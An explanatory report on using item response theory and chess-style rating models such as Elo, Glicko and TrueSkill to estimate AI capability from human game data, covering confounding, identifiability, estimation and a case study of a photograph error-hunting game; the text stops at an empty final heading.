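# Estimating AI capability from human game data with item response and player-skill models

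## Why players' results do not measure an AI directly

Many games now include an AI. People play against it or with it, try to trick it, guess whether it made a picture, or ask it for a hint. Each round leaves a record of who played, what they faced, whether they succeeded and often how long they took. Researchers use these records to estimate the AI's capability, with statistical tools that come mostly from educational testing and chess rating.

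Players' results are largely records of people. A success rate depends on the AI, but also on the skill of the people who happened to play, the difficulty of what they faced, the time they took and how tired they were. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that even scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers put to AI systems, support only an inference about capability, though developers often present them as direct measurements. That inference rests on a theory, usually unstated, of what being capable at the task means. Much game data adds another source of error, because the results also depend on a person, whereas the AI answers benchmark questions itself.

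### The basic terms

A *respondent* is a human player or an AI that gives answers or makes moves. An *item* is one thing a respondent reacts to, such as a question, an image, a game position or an answer from an AI. An item can also be a whole video game, as in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), where the respondents are the AI programs that play the games.

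*Ability*, written θ, is a respondent's unobserved skill, which an analyst infers from the pattern of successes and failures. For human players, this report usually calls it *player skill*. *Difficulty*, written b, is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item, ignoring guessing, so ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A respondent of ability 4 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 4, a higher chance on easier items and a lower chance on harder ones.

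The models use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 60% chance about 0.41, and a 40% chance about −0.41. A player who succeeds 95% of the time cannot improve by ten percentage points, but log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the models can add and subtract ability and difficulty without producing an impossible chance of success.

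The *capability parameter* is the term in a model that represents the AI. Depending on the game, it may be an ability, part of an item's difficulty, or a boost to the players.

A *confounder* is something that affects the result and also differs between the AIs being compared, so ignoring it distorts the comparison. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from benchmark testing, where an AI may get an item right simply because it memorised something similar in training. If only one of two AIs has seen the questions before, part of the gap between their scores comes from that exposure.

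### Two versions of one AI

Suppose a company runs a game in which players try to catch an AI's errors. Each player sees one wrong answer and either spots the error or misses it. The company has 100 players try each of two versions of the AI to learn which one makes errors that are harder to spot.

| Players | Version 1: errors caught | Version 2: errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
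| Weak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Strong players caught version 2's errors more often than version 1's, and so did weak players. Version 2 still looks clearly better in the bottom row, where players caught only 38% of its errors, because it met mostly weak players while version 1 met mostly strong ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If each version had met 50 strong and 50 weak players, with the same rates within each group, players would have caught 40% of version 1's errors and 50% of version 2's.

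On the log-odds scale, version 2's errors are 0.44 easier to catch for strong players and 0.54 easier for weak players. In the pooled figures, its errors appear 0.57 harder to catch.

More data would not help. With 100,000 players per version in the same proportions, the company would get the same 52% and 38% and be more confident in the wrong answer. Averaging is safe when the errors in a score are random and cancel out, but an uneven mix of players pushes the score in the same direction every time. Classical test theory assumes random errors, and Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI evaluations still follow this older tradition.

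Player skill always affects the result, but it is a confounder here only because the mix of skill differs between versions. Randomly assigning players to versions would balance the two groups, apart from chance differences. Without random assignment, the analyst has to adjust for skill, which is not known in advance and must be estimated from the same results used to estimate the AI's capability.

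The mix of players can easily differ between versions of an AI. A game might launch with version 1 and a few hundred enthusiasts, then introduce version 2 just as a crowd of newcomers arrives. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that drew more than 50,000 participants within weeks. Players asked an AI questions about photographs, hoping for a wrong answer, and marked each reply right or wrong. The developers secretly told the AI to answer wrongly on some photographs, which let them check the players' marking. On these photographs, about 35% of participants had an accuracy of 90–100%, about 26% had 0–10%, and the rest fell in between. Some of the low scorers may have lacked effort more than skill, but either would affect the catch rate in much the same way.

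Even a fair catch rate measures only how visible the errors are, which is what the company asked about. A version that made just one error a month would do badly on it if that error were glaring.

### Difficulty, time and fatigue

Yadav and colleagues saw this problem in their own game and proposed, as future work, a probabilistic model that would use player skill, image difficulty, response time and fatigue to estimate the AI's capabilities more accurately.

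Differences in task difficulty can confound a comparison, just as differences in players' skill can. If version 1 gets photographs of one cat on a sofa and version 2 gets crowded street markets, the scores reflect the difficulty of the photographs as well as the ability of each version. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from schools. An AI tutor picks exercises to suit each pupil, and by the end of the year the pupils answer most of them correctly. They may have learned a great deal, or the tutor may have gradually chosen easier exercises.

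An AI in a game can change the game's difficulty. In the game behind *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (2022), players wrote questions to beat an AI that the researchers retrained five times during the game. Performance on the questions fell from 0.74 to 0.66 as retraining continued. The researchers attribute this to the stronger opponent, which drove players to write questions that were also harder for other models. Someone who saw only the falling score might have concluded that the AI was getting worse.

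*Response time*, the time a respondent takes on an item, is harder to interpret. In people, it reflects deliberation, effort and the trade-off between speed and accuracy. A fast answer may come from an expert who saw the error at once or from someone clicking through to the next picture. Jo and Wilson note that for most AI systems, the delay depends largely on hardware, network traffic and how the operator batches requests, and has little to do with ability. Systems that decide how long to reason are a partial exception. It is also unclear whether response time is a confounder, because a subtler error may take longer to find, which would make time part of how the AI affects the result.

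Players get tired over a session. If version 2 always appears in the second half, tired players will miss more of its errors and it will look better than it is. But players also learn as they go, which helps them catch more errors and makes version 2 look worse. Truong and colleagues count fatigue, learning and shifts in strategy as changes within a session. The same item can become easier or harder depending on its place in the sequence, and an analyst cannot assume in advance which effect will be larger.

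### Four places for the AI

What the capability parameter means depends on what the AI is doing in the game.

In some games, such as the photograph game, players look for questions that the AI gets wrong. The AI's capability parameter is then part of the difficulty, which is how hard it is for a player of a given skill to find such a question.

In some games, the AI makes the material that players judge. Players might guess whether a person or a machine painted a picture, or choose the better of two AI answers, as visitors to the website Chatbot Arena do. The AI's capability parameter is how hard its work is to tell from a person's in the guessing game, and how strongly players prefer its answers in the choosing game, all else being equal.

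When the AI is a fellow player, it plays the same games as people under the same scoring. *AI GameStore* (2026) compares models and human players in this way on one collection of games. The AI's capability parameter is then an ability like any player's, and it can be placed on the same scale as theirs if the games work the same way for the AI and for people.

When the AI is a **helper**, it advises a human who makes the moves. The capability parameter, called the boost, is how much the AI's help adds to a player's log-odds of success on a given item.

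Raw results can easily mislead readers about how much an AI helps a player. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used timed puzzles in the board games Connect Four and Othello. With AI assistance, players had six minutes to find a Connect Four win in five moves. Alone, they had three minutes to find a win in four. The researchers chose puzzles with similar patterns, which suited a study of how people perform afterwards on their own. But the difference between the assisted and unassisted success rates would reflect the longer puzzles and extra time as well as the AI's help.

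### From reading tests and chess to AI

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils of Copenhagen schools who had struggled badly with reading. The mathematician Georg Rasch took on the task and describes it in *On Specific Objectivity*. The pupils had taken repeated reading tests, but each text was chosen to suit the pupil's level, so the texts generally got harder over the years. A pupil who made ten errors at age nine and ten at age twelve might therefore have improved a great deal. To compare the texts, Rasch and his colleagues had about 500 pupils each read two or three of them in January 1952. Error counts on neighbouring texts were roughly proportional across pupils, so Rasch could give one number to each text and another to each reader.

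Rasch then developed a similar model for right-or-wrong answers, which he published in 1960 and which is now named after him. According to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, researchers in the United States independently developed much the same theory. Louis Thurstone had already placed questions and test-takers on one scale in 1925, locating each question at the ability where half of test-takers would get it right. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, published a full statistical treatment in 1952, and Allan Birnbaum later recast it in the logistic form that most people use today. This family of models is called *item response theory*, or IRT. Lord chose models according to the data, while Rasch came to think that data must meet certain requirements for proper measurement to be possible.

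A similar idea developed separately in chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and strong chess player, devised a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. Players who do better than predicted gain points, and players who do worse lose them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952, the same year as Lord's monograph and Rasch's reading experiment. Truong and colleagues observe that this model is formally equivalent to the Rasch model, with the opponent's ability in place of the item's difficulty. One limit of the method is that Elo ratings compare players with their contemporaries, and there is still no agreed way to rank champions from generations that never played each other.

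Both traditions have since been used to evaluate AI. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied IRT to AI programs playing Atari games and to the entries in a general video-game competition. Chatbot Arena turned visitors' choices between answers into chess-style ratings. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One advantage they name, which Rasch also needed for his readers, is that ability estimates, unlike raw pass rates, stay on a common scale when different models answer different items.

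Truong and colleagues stress that this advantage holds only when the model describes the responses correctly. They say estimates become biased when, for example, a test draws on several abilities but the model allows for only one. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo note that their own estimates may change if the analysis includes different systems or games.

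## How the models separate skill from difficulty

The models put a player's skill and an item's difficulty on the same log-odds scale and subtract the difficulty from the skill. When an analyst compares two items attempted by the same player, the player's skill therefore cancels out.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives the chance P that a respondent of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b:

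P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here e is the constant 2.718. Written in log-odds, the same model is a subtraction:

log-odds of success = θ − b

The unit of this scale is the *logit*. A player of ability 1 has log-odds of 1 on an item of difficulty 0, a 73% chance of success, and log-odds of −1 on an item of difficulty 2, a 27% chance. A weaker player of ability −1 has chances of 27% and 5% on the same two items, and an expert of ability 3 has chances of 95% and 73%. The percentages differ between players, but the gap between the items is 2 logits for every player, because the ability θ cancels out in (θ − 0) − (θ − 2) = 2.

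Skill also cancels out in simple counts. Under the Rasch model, about 88% of the players who solved exactly one of these two items will have solved the easier one, which is odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. These odds are the same for beginners and experts. An analyst can therefore estimate the gap in difficulty without estimating anyone's skill, by counting how many of these players solved each item and taking the logarithm of the ratio.

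Suppose that each player in the error-catching game of the previous section met one error from each version of the AI, and that 13 players caught only version 1's error while 7 caught only version 2's. Version 2's error is then estimated to be ln(13/7) = 0.62 logits harder to catch. Because only these 20 players inform the estimate, its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.5, so either error could be the harder one to catch.

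Two players can also be compared using the items that only one of them solved, and the difficulty of those items drops out of the comparison. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*. The short article *Objectivity* states that item difficulties must not depend on which people took the test, and that people's measures must not depend on which items they were given. Rasch started from these requirements, and *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* follows his reasoning from them to the equation above.

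### Discrimination and guessing

Real items often differ in more than difficulty. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each item a discrimination a as well:

log-odds of success = a(θ − b)

The discrimination parameter a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with skill around the item's difficulty. When a is small, strong and weak respondents do almost equally well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination questions in AI benchmarks had wrong answer keys, so estimating a can help find faulty questions.

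With a discrimination parameter, player ability no longer cancels out when two items are compared. Suppose item X has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and item Y has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty −1. A player of ability 1 has an 88% chance of succeeding on X and 73% on Y, while a player of ability −1 has a 12% chance on X and 50% on Y. X is therefore easier than Y for the first player but harder for the second. Similarly, if experts easily spot one AI's errors but novices almost never do, while all players have a moderate chance of spotting another AI's errors, no single number can rank the two AIs for all players.

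Discrimination also changes how answers count towards ability. Under the Rasch model, respondents who answered the same items and got the same number right receive the same ability. Under the 2PL, success on a more discriminating item counts for more. Jo and Wilson point out that two AIs with equal accuracy can therefore receive different abilities. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) fitted both models to the results of 166 coding agents on the same benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The 2PL described the results better, but the two sets of abilities correlated at 0.995. With a common set of that many tasks, the choice of model hardly affects the ranking. It can matter more when each player sees only a handful of items and the items differ between players.

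The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a guessing parameter c, the chance of success that remains even for a respondent of extremely low ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If players choose between "human" and "machine" and the guessing parameter c is 0.5, a player whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 75% of the time, half the time through guessing and half of the remaining time through skill. Leaving c out would make the hardest items look easier than they are. Estimating c is difficult because only the weakest players' answers carry much information about it, so analysts often fix it at one divided by the number of options.

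### An opponent in place of the item

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one player beats another are the first player's ability minus the second's. Two players who never met can be compared through an opponent they both faced, because that opponent's ability cancels when one player's log-odds are subtracted from the other's, as item difficulty does in the Rasch model.

Elo's system uses the same curve in other units. Morrison (2019), in *Comparing Elo, Glicko, IRT, and Bayesian IRT Statistical Models*, gives the usual chess formula for the expected score E of a player rated P against an opponent rated O:

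E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(P − O)/400))

One logit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points. A player rated 174 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.73, the same as a player of ability 1 on an item of difficulty 0.

Elo differs from the Rasch model in how it arrives at the estimates. After each game, it adjusts the rating by a fraction of the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − E)

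The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player rated 1500 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 1700. If K is 32, a common value in chess, the weaker player gains about 24 points by winning or loses about 8 by losing, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Players could calculate this rating update by hand, which mattered before computers. The drawback of this simple method is that the rating depends on the order of the games. Suppose a player with a 90% chance of winning each game plays ten against the same opponent and wins nine, as expected. With K at 32, the player's rating ends about four points lower than it started if the loss comes last and about four points higher if it comes first. A smaller K reduces this noise but makes the rating slower to reflect real improvement. One American chess formula therefore lowers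 K as players gain experience. In a four-game tournament, it gives a K of 100 to a newcomer with four earlier games and about 15 to an established player.

A continually updated rating suits people, who improve and get rusty. The skill of a frozen AI version doesn't change, so it is better to fit the model to all its games at once, weighting early and late games equally.

*Glicko*, a system by the statistician Mark Glickman, adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating, called the rating deviation. A new player's deviation typically starts at 350 points, shrinks with every game, and grows again while the player is away. Ratings with larger deviations change more after each game. If a new player beats an equally rated opponent with a deviation of 50, the new player's rating rises by about 175 points and their deviation falls to about 248. An established player with a deviation of 50 would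 gain about 7 points from the same win. Results against opponents of uncertain strength change a player's rating less.

*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, also keeps an average and an uncertainty for each player, and it allows for luck in the result. Morrison notes that Elo and Glicko assume one player against another. TrueSkill handles teams by adding up the members' performances, which makes it a natural candidate for games in which people and AIs share a side. A later version, TrueSkill Through Time, also revises old ratings. For example, if a player beat someone who later turns out to have been very strong at the time, the model raises the winner's rating for that period.

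### What the data cannot determine

If an analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted chances stay the same. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and the analyst has to choose, for instance by setting the average player or the average item to 0. Readers need to know that choice to interpret an ability of 1.3. Centring chess ratings near 1500 is the same kind of convention.

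Analysts also choose the unit. In the 2PL, doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged, so analysts often set the standard deviation of ability to 1. The Rasch model sets the unit by fixing the discrimination at 1, but logits from separate games are still not interchangeable. In a game with more luck, the same group of players will spread over fewer logits. An AI 1 logit above the average player in a dice game may therefore have a larger edge in skill than an AI 1 logit above the average player in chess.

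A harder problem arises when different groups of players face entirely different items. Suppose enthusiasts met only version 1 of an AI and newcomers met only version 2. Raising every enthusiast's ability and the difficulty of version 1's errors by the same amount would leave the model's predictions unchanged. So if the enthusiasts caught many errors, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether they were skilled or the errors were easy, even with a million players.

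Software may still print an answer, because its built-in assumptions stand in for the missing data. For example, Bulut wanted to know how much of coding agents' ability came from the language model and how much from the *scaffold*, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. On the full data, the analysis attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold. Bulut warns that for most agents this split depended more on the assumed distributions than on the results. He then kept only the 35 runs in which every model had worked in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In this connected core, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%. The core is small, and the interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%.

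The remedy is a *connected design*, in which a chain of shared players or items links everything the analyst wants to compare. The most direct way to create a link is to give the same players both versions, ideally in random order. Another is to use a set of *anchors*, such as 20 errors that the company shows every player in every season. If newcomers catch fewer of the anchor errors than the enthusiasts did, the model can attribute the drop to the players. This works only while the anchors keep their difficulty, and an error becomes easier to catch once players have discussed it on a forum.

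Analysts can also reuse difficulties from an earlier study. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) took item difficulties from human test-takers, held them fixed and scored language models on them, which placed the models on the human scale. This assumes measurement invariance, meaning that an item is as hard for an AI as for a person of equal ability. Randomly assigning players to versions can also separate skill from difficulty, even if no player plays both versions, because it balances the groups' average skill.

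Overall scores are also hard to compare when the pool of items changes. The chapter *Data* in the online textbook from Stanford University's AIMS Lab describes LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems. Older AIs attempted the first 713 or 880 problems, and newer ones attempted all 1,055. Their overall scores come from different tests, but the early problems they all attempted can link those scores.

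Two pools of players can be linked too weakly for their ratings to be compared reliably. Morrison mentions young chess players who compete only in junior tournaments and whose ratings turn out to be wrong when they move to adult ones. If only one junior has played a few games against adults, the two pools are connected, but every comparison between them depends on those few games.

### From answers to estimates

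Estimation starts from the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole record of successes and failures for a given set of abilities and difficulties. The analyst computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual outcomes, which assumes that outcomes are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed (local independence). The best estimates are the abilities and difficulties that make the observed record most probable.

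*Joint maximum likelihood* treats every ability and every difficulty as an unknown number. It starts from rough guesses, then alternates between improving the abilities with the difficulties fixed and improving the difficulties with the abilities fixed, until the estimates stop changing. For example, suppose a player got items of difficulty −1 and 0 right and an item of difficulty 1 wrong. With a starting ability of 0, the Rasch model predicts 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.5 successes. The player had 2, so the ability estimate must go up. The method divides the surplus of 0.5 by 0.64, the sum of P(1 − P) over the three items, and moves the ability to 0.78. The next step gives 0.80, where the model predicts 2 successes, and the search stops. An Elo update also uses the surplus, result minus expectation, but here the data determine the size of the step.

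Joint maximum likelihood must estimate a separate ability for each player, so its errors do not average out as the number of players grows. When everyone answers the same two items, it doubles the difference in difficulty, giving a gap of 4 logits where the true gap is 2, even with a million players. The exaggeration shrinks with more items per player, to roughly 3% with 30 items, but many games collect only a few answers from each person.

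*Marginal maximum likelihood* avoids this by treating the players as a sample from a population, usually one with normally distributed ability. It assigns each player a range of possible abilities, weighted by how common each ability is in the population and how well it fits the player's answers. It then re-estimates the difficulties using these weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Because it doesn't estimate an exact ability for each player during this process, the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of players. Once the difficulties have settled, the analyst can estimate each player's ability.

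In *Bayesian fitting*, the analyst gives every unknown a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. The result is a *posterior*, a distribution of plausible values after seeing the data, which analysts usually explore by drawing thousands of random samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In a hierarchical version, such as the one Hofmann and colleagues used, the analyst also estimates the priors' averages and spreads from the data. This leads to *partial pooling*, which pulls each player's estimate towards the group average, strongly for a player with three answers and hardly at all for one with three hundred.

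### Perfect scores and three answers each

A player who gets everything right has no finite maximum-likelihood ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. Perfect records are common in short sessions. A player with an even chance on each of three items has a one-in-four chance of getting all of them right or all of them wrong. The table shows the Rasch estimates for players who answered items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, with and without a prior that gives ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

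| Correct answers | Maximum likelihood | Most probable ability with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −0.93 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | ∞ | 0.93 |

The prior makes every estimate finite, but an estimate from three answers is still imprecise. The standard error of the 0.80 in the table is about 1.3 logits, compared with a typical 0.14 in Bulut's data, where each agent attempted 500 tasks. With the prior, the uncertainty about a player with two correct answers falls only from 1 logit before the session to about 0.8 after it.

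Dropping the players who won or lost every game would be worse, since it would remove many of the best and worst. Morrison fitted the Rasch model to simulated games and added two dummy players, one who beat everybody and one who lost to everybody. They act as a crude prior by giving every real player at least one win and one loss.

Studies with very short tests can still reach sound conclusions about groups. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimated people's ability to solve problems alone from three questions each and stabilised the estimates with partial pooling. Its main finding was that this ability is distinct from the ability to solve problems with an AI's help. Noisy measurement alone could produce this result, because two noisy measures of the same ability also disagree. The researchers checked this using participants who had answered six questions alone, in two separate rounds.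 The two abilities remained distinct after the researchers used the agreement between rounds to correct for noise.

But partial pooling can distort a comparison of AIs. If version 1 met stronger players and the model pulls all skill estimates towards a single average, it will underestimate those players' skill and make version 1's errors look easier to catch than they are. Giving each group of players its own average solves this, as long as shared players or anchors link the groups.

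### How the methods compare

Morrison tested the chess and the educational methods on the same data. She simulated players with known abilities, let them play random opponents and checked how closely each method's estimates correlated with the truth. These are her results for 150 players, each with an average of 5, 15 or 30 games:

| Method | 5 games | 15 games | 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games won | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
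| Elo | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Glicko | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Rasch, maximum likelihood | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Rasch, Bayesian | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2PL, maximum likelihood | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 2PL, Bayesian | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The number of games mattered far more than the choice between Elo and Rasch. Increasing the number of players from 50 to 150 did not help, because each player still had the same number of games. The 2PL did badly because it had to estimate a separate discrimination for every opponent from very few games. On simulated school tests, where every pupil answered every question, the 2PL did best, but only when the questions differed in discrimination and there were enough pupils and questions. With 500 pupils and 30 questions that differed in discrimination, the Bayesian 2PL reached 0.93 and the Bayesian Rasch model 0.91.

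The share of games won did well because Morrison paired the players at random. Online games usually match players of similar skill, so everyone wins about half the time. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues found that average scores also did well on one benchmark that all the AIs took in full. The averages correlated at 0.99 with Rasch abilities and gave the same ranking. Item response and player-skill models are worth using when respondents face different items or opponents.

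Glicko probably did poorly because of how the simulation was set up. The players' abilities never changed and they all played similar numbers of games, so tracking uncertainty could add little, and Morrison used default settings. She also used real games from the chess site Lichess to predict the next game of 112 players after 30 games each. The Rasch model's predictions matched the actual results best, scoring about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of games won scored 0.32, Glicko 0.27 and Elo 0.26. With one predicted game per player, these differences are too small to be strong evidence that any method is better.

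The simple methods ran much faster. Elo took under a second for 150 players with 30 games each, while the Bayesian 2PL took almost half an hour. The Bayesian models could not run on the Lichess data because Morrison's set-up needed a table with a cell for every possible pair of some 12,000 players, which is much larger than a list of the games played. TrueSkill may be a useful compromise when data are scarce. Lee's *Estimating student ability and problem difficulty using Item Response Theory and TrueSkill* compared the two methods on homework from an online course. Both predicted students' success about equally well when there were many students, but with few students IRT failed to produce estimates and TrueSkill still worked.

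### Many players and few AIs

AI benchmarks usually have few respondents and many items, the reverse of a school exam. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the estimates. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated answers under three IRT models. They then tried to recover the known values with four estimation tools, in 18,000 conditions overall. Two of the tools were marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The other two, which were faster, were variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, and a neural network that learns the abilities and item parameters together.

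The classical tools could become too slow or fail on large benchmarks. The fast tools kept running, but their rankings and item parameters could be unreliable when there were few AIs or when the AIs' abilities were not normally distributed. According to Bulut, the study found that 30 respondents are too few to recover item parameters well.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), for example, fitted a 2PL model to only 15 AIs, and the model did not converge. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, even though the discriminations were restrained. A Rasch-type model converged on the same data.

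The models estimate a respondent's ability mainly from that respondent's answers, and an item's parameters mainly from all respondents' answers to that item. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) varied the number of items and the number of respondents separately in simulations. Adding items mainly improved the accuracy of the ability estimates, while adding respondents mainly improved that of the item parameters.

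In a typical human game, thousands of players give a few answers each. The warning about 30 respondents therefore does not apply to items that many people have tried, even if only two AIs are in the study. The data determine each player's ability poorly, but thousands of imprecisely measured players can together determine an item's difficulty precisely. This helps when the AI's capability is part of the difficulty, as in error-catching. If the AI is itself a player, its ability can also be estimated precisely, provided it attempts many items whose difficulties people's answers have already established.

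Parameters that depend on AIs alone are hard to estimate when there are few AIs. Three AIs are too few to show whether an item discriminates differently among AIs than among people, or how widely AI ability varies. In Bulut's simulated benchmarks with only six scaffolds, the 95% intervals for new combinations of model and scaffold contained the true value only 82–92% of the time. With a handful of AIs, it is safer to estimate each one's ability separately than to treat them as a sample from a population of AIs.

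The number of items per AI also limits how precisely the versions can be compared. Suppose each version's errors vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and the game shows 20 errors from each. Even with unlimited players, the difference between the two versions' average difficulties has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, because another 20 errors would have given a different average. Reducing that standard error requires showing more errors from each version.

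Jiang and colleagues' concern about unusual ability distributions applies fully to human players, who can also form clusters. In the photograph game of Yadav and colleagues, many people marked nearly everything right and many others marked nearly everything wrong. A model that assumes one bell-shaped population will misjudge both groups, especially players with few answers.

Their advice to check recovery by simulation, which Bulut reports and follows, also applies to human games. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treated its fitted values as the truth, generated new answers from them, refitted the model, and compared the two sets of values on the same scale. For a human game, the simulation should copy who met which version and how many answers each player gave, because a simulation in which everyone answers everything would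 hide the missing links. This check can reveal that a design has too few answers or too little overlap, but not that the model is wrong, because the simulated players follow the model exactly.

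## Players who hunt for an AI's mistakes

When players hunt for an AI's mistakes, the difficulty of finding one depends partly on the AI's strength. The analyst has to separate that strength from the players' skill and from the material they search. The photograph game of Yadav and colleagues shows how hard this is, because its developers proposed both a rule for deciding which players to believe and an equation for player skill.

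### The photograph game

The game ran in 2024 as an app inside the messaging service Telegram. Its developers call the method *gamified adversarial prompting*. Each session had ten photographs, with at most 120 seconds for each. The player typed a question that the AI might get wrong, read the answer and marked it "Correct" or "Wrong". The player could ask another question about the same photograph after marking an answer "Correct", but the game moved on to the next photograph after a "Wrong".

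The developers had no answer key for questions that players made up, so they mixed two kinds of photograph without telling players which was which. Five of the ten photographs were *tainted*. They came from a pool of 1,000 simple pictures, each with at most two objects, and the developers had checked that the AI described every one fully and correctly. For randomly chosen questions about these pictures, the game instructed the AI to include a small inaccuracy in its answer. The other five photographs, the *untainted* ones, showed busier scenes, and the AI answered questions about them as accurately as it could.

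Players earned 20 points for each planted error they flagged and none on untainted photographs. The maximum was 100 points per session. Players lost no points for a false flag, but it ended play on that photograph and any chance of earning 20 points there. If the game altered half the answers, a player who flagged every first answer without reading it would average 50 points. The quality of the questions didn't affect the score, because the AI was as likely to plant an error in reply to a dull question as to a clever one. The scoring therefore rewarded careful reading but not the hard questions the developers also wanted.

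Yadav and colleagues also worried that players might learn to recognise the simple pictures, realise that only those counted, and mark the rest carelessly. The developers checked samples of the data by hand over time and found no sign of this.

Cash prizes and the promise of cryptocurrency helped attract more than 50,000 participants to the game. But about 70% of accounts did nothing in a typical week, and the developers suspect that many belonged to bots set up to collect the rewards. About 30% played at least once a week, and fewer than 3% played more than one session. Most active players therefore produced only five scored photographs a week. Even in the best case, where a player has a 50% chance of success on each photograph, five results leave a standard error of about 0.9 logits on the player's estimated Rasch ability.

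Such short records can also produce very high or very low accuracy by chance. Accuracy here means the share of a player's "Wrong" flags on tainted photographs that were right. It had two peaks, with 35% of participants at 90–100% and 26% at 0–10%, which the developers took as a sign that the game separated skilled players from unskilled ones. But someone who flags a single answer can only score 0% or 100%. If half the answers were wrong and everyone flagged two at random, a quarter of players would score 0% and another quarter 100%. With five random flags each, only about 3% would score 0%. How much of the pattern reflects skill therefore depends on how many flags each player made.

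### When to believe a flag

The developers wanted to know which flags on untainted photographs pointed to real errors. They used Bayes' rule, which combines how often a player flags wrong answers, how often the player flags good ones, and how common wrong answers are:

chance that a flag is right = (flag rate on wrong answers × share wrong) / (flag rate on wrong answers × share wrong + flag rate on good answers × share good)

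They calculated this from the tainted photographs, updated it after each new one, and kept a question from an untainted photograph when the result was above 0.8.

A player might flag 90% of planted errors and 10% of good answers. If the game plants errors in half the answers, the share of the player's flags that are right is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, which easily passes the 0.8 threshold. On untainted photographs, the share of wrong answers is the AI's own error rate, which the developers did not choose and did not know. If the AI gets a fifth of the questions wrong, the share of the same player's flags that are right drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The player should then fail the threshold, but the filter's estimate is still 90%.

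| AI's error rate on untainted photographs | Share of this player's flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 31% | 80% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |

The filter assumes, as Yadav and colleagues state, that a flag means the same on both kinds of photograph. This becomes less plausible as the AI improves, because natural errors become rarer while the rate of planted errors stays where the developers set it. Players may also judge answers less reliably in busy scenes. If a fifth of the AI's answers there were wrong, a player who caught only 60% of the errors and flagged 20% of the good answers would be right in about 43% of their flags.

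A few false flags do little harm when the goal is to collect training material. The developers had staff write correct answers to the selected questions anyway, and after the AI was trained on 2,683 of these questions, its score on 1,000 others roughly tripled. False flags do more harm to an estimate of capability, because they count directly as errors by the AI.

Researchers can run the same arithmetic backwards to estimate the error rate, as epidemiologists do when they correct for an imperfect medical test. If the player flags 26% of answers on untainted photographs, the error rate p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, which gives p = 0.20. This corrects for the player's marking mistakes, provided the player marks equally well on both kinds of photograph. The estimate still depends on the player's skill at asking questions, since a better hunter would draw more errors from the same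 AI.

### The proposed equation for skill

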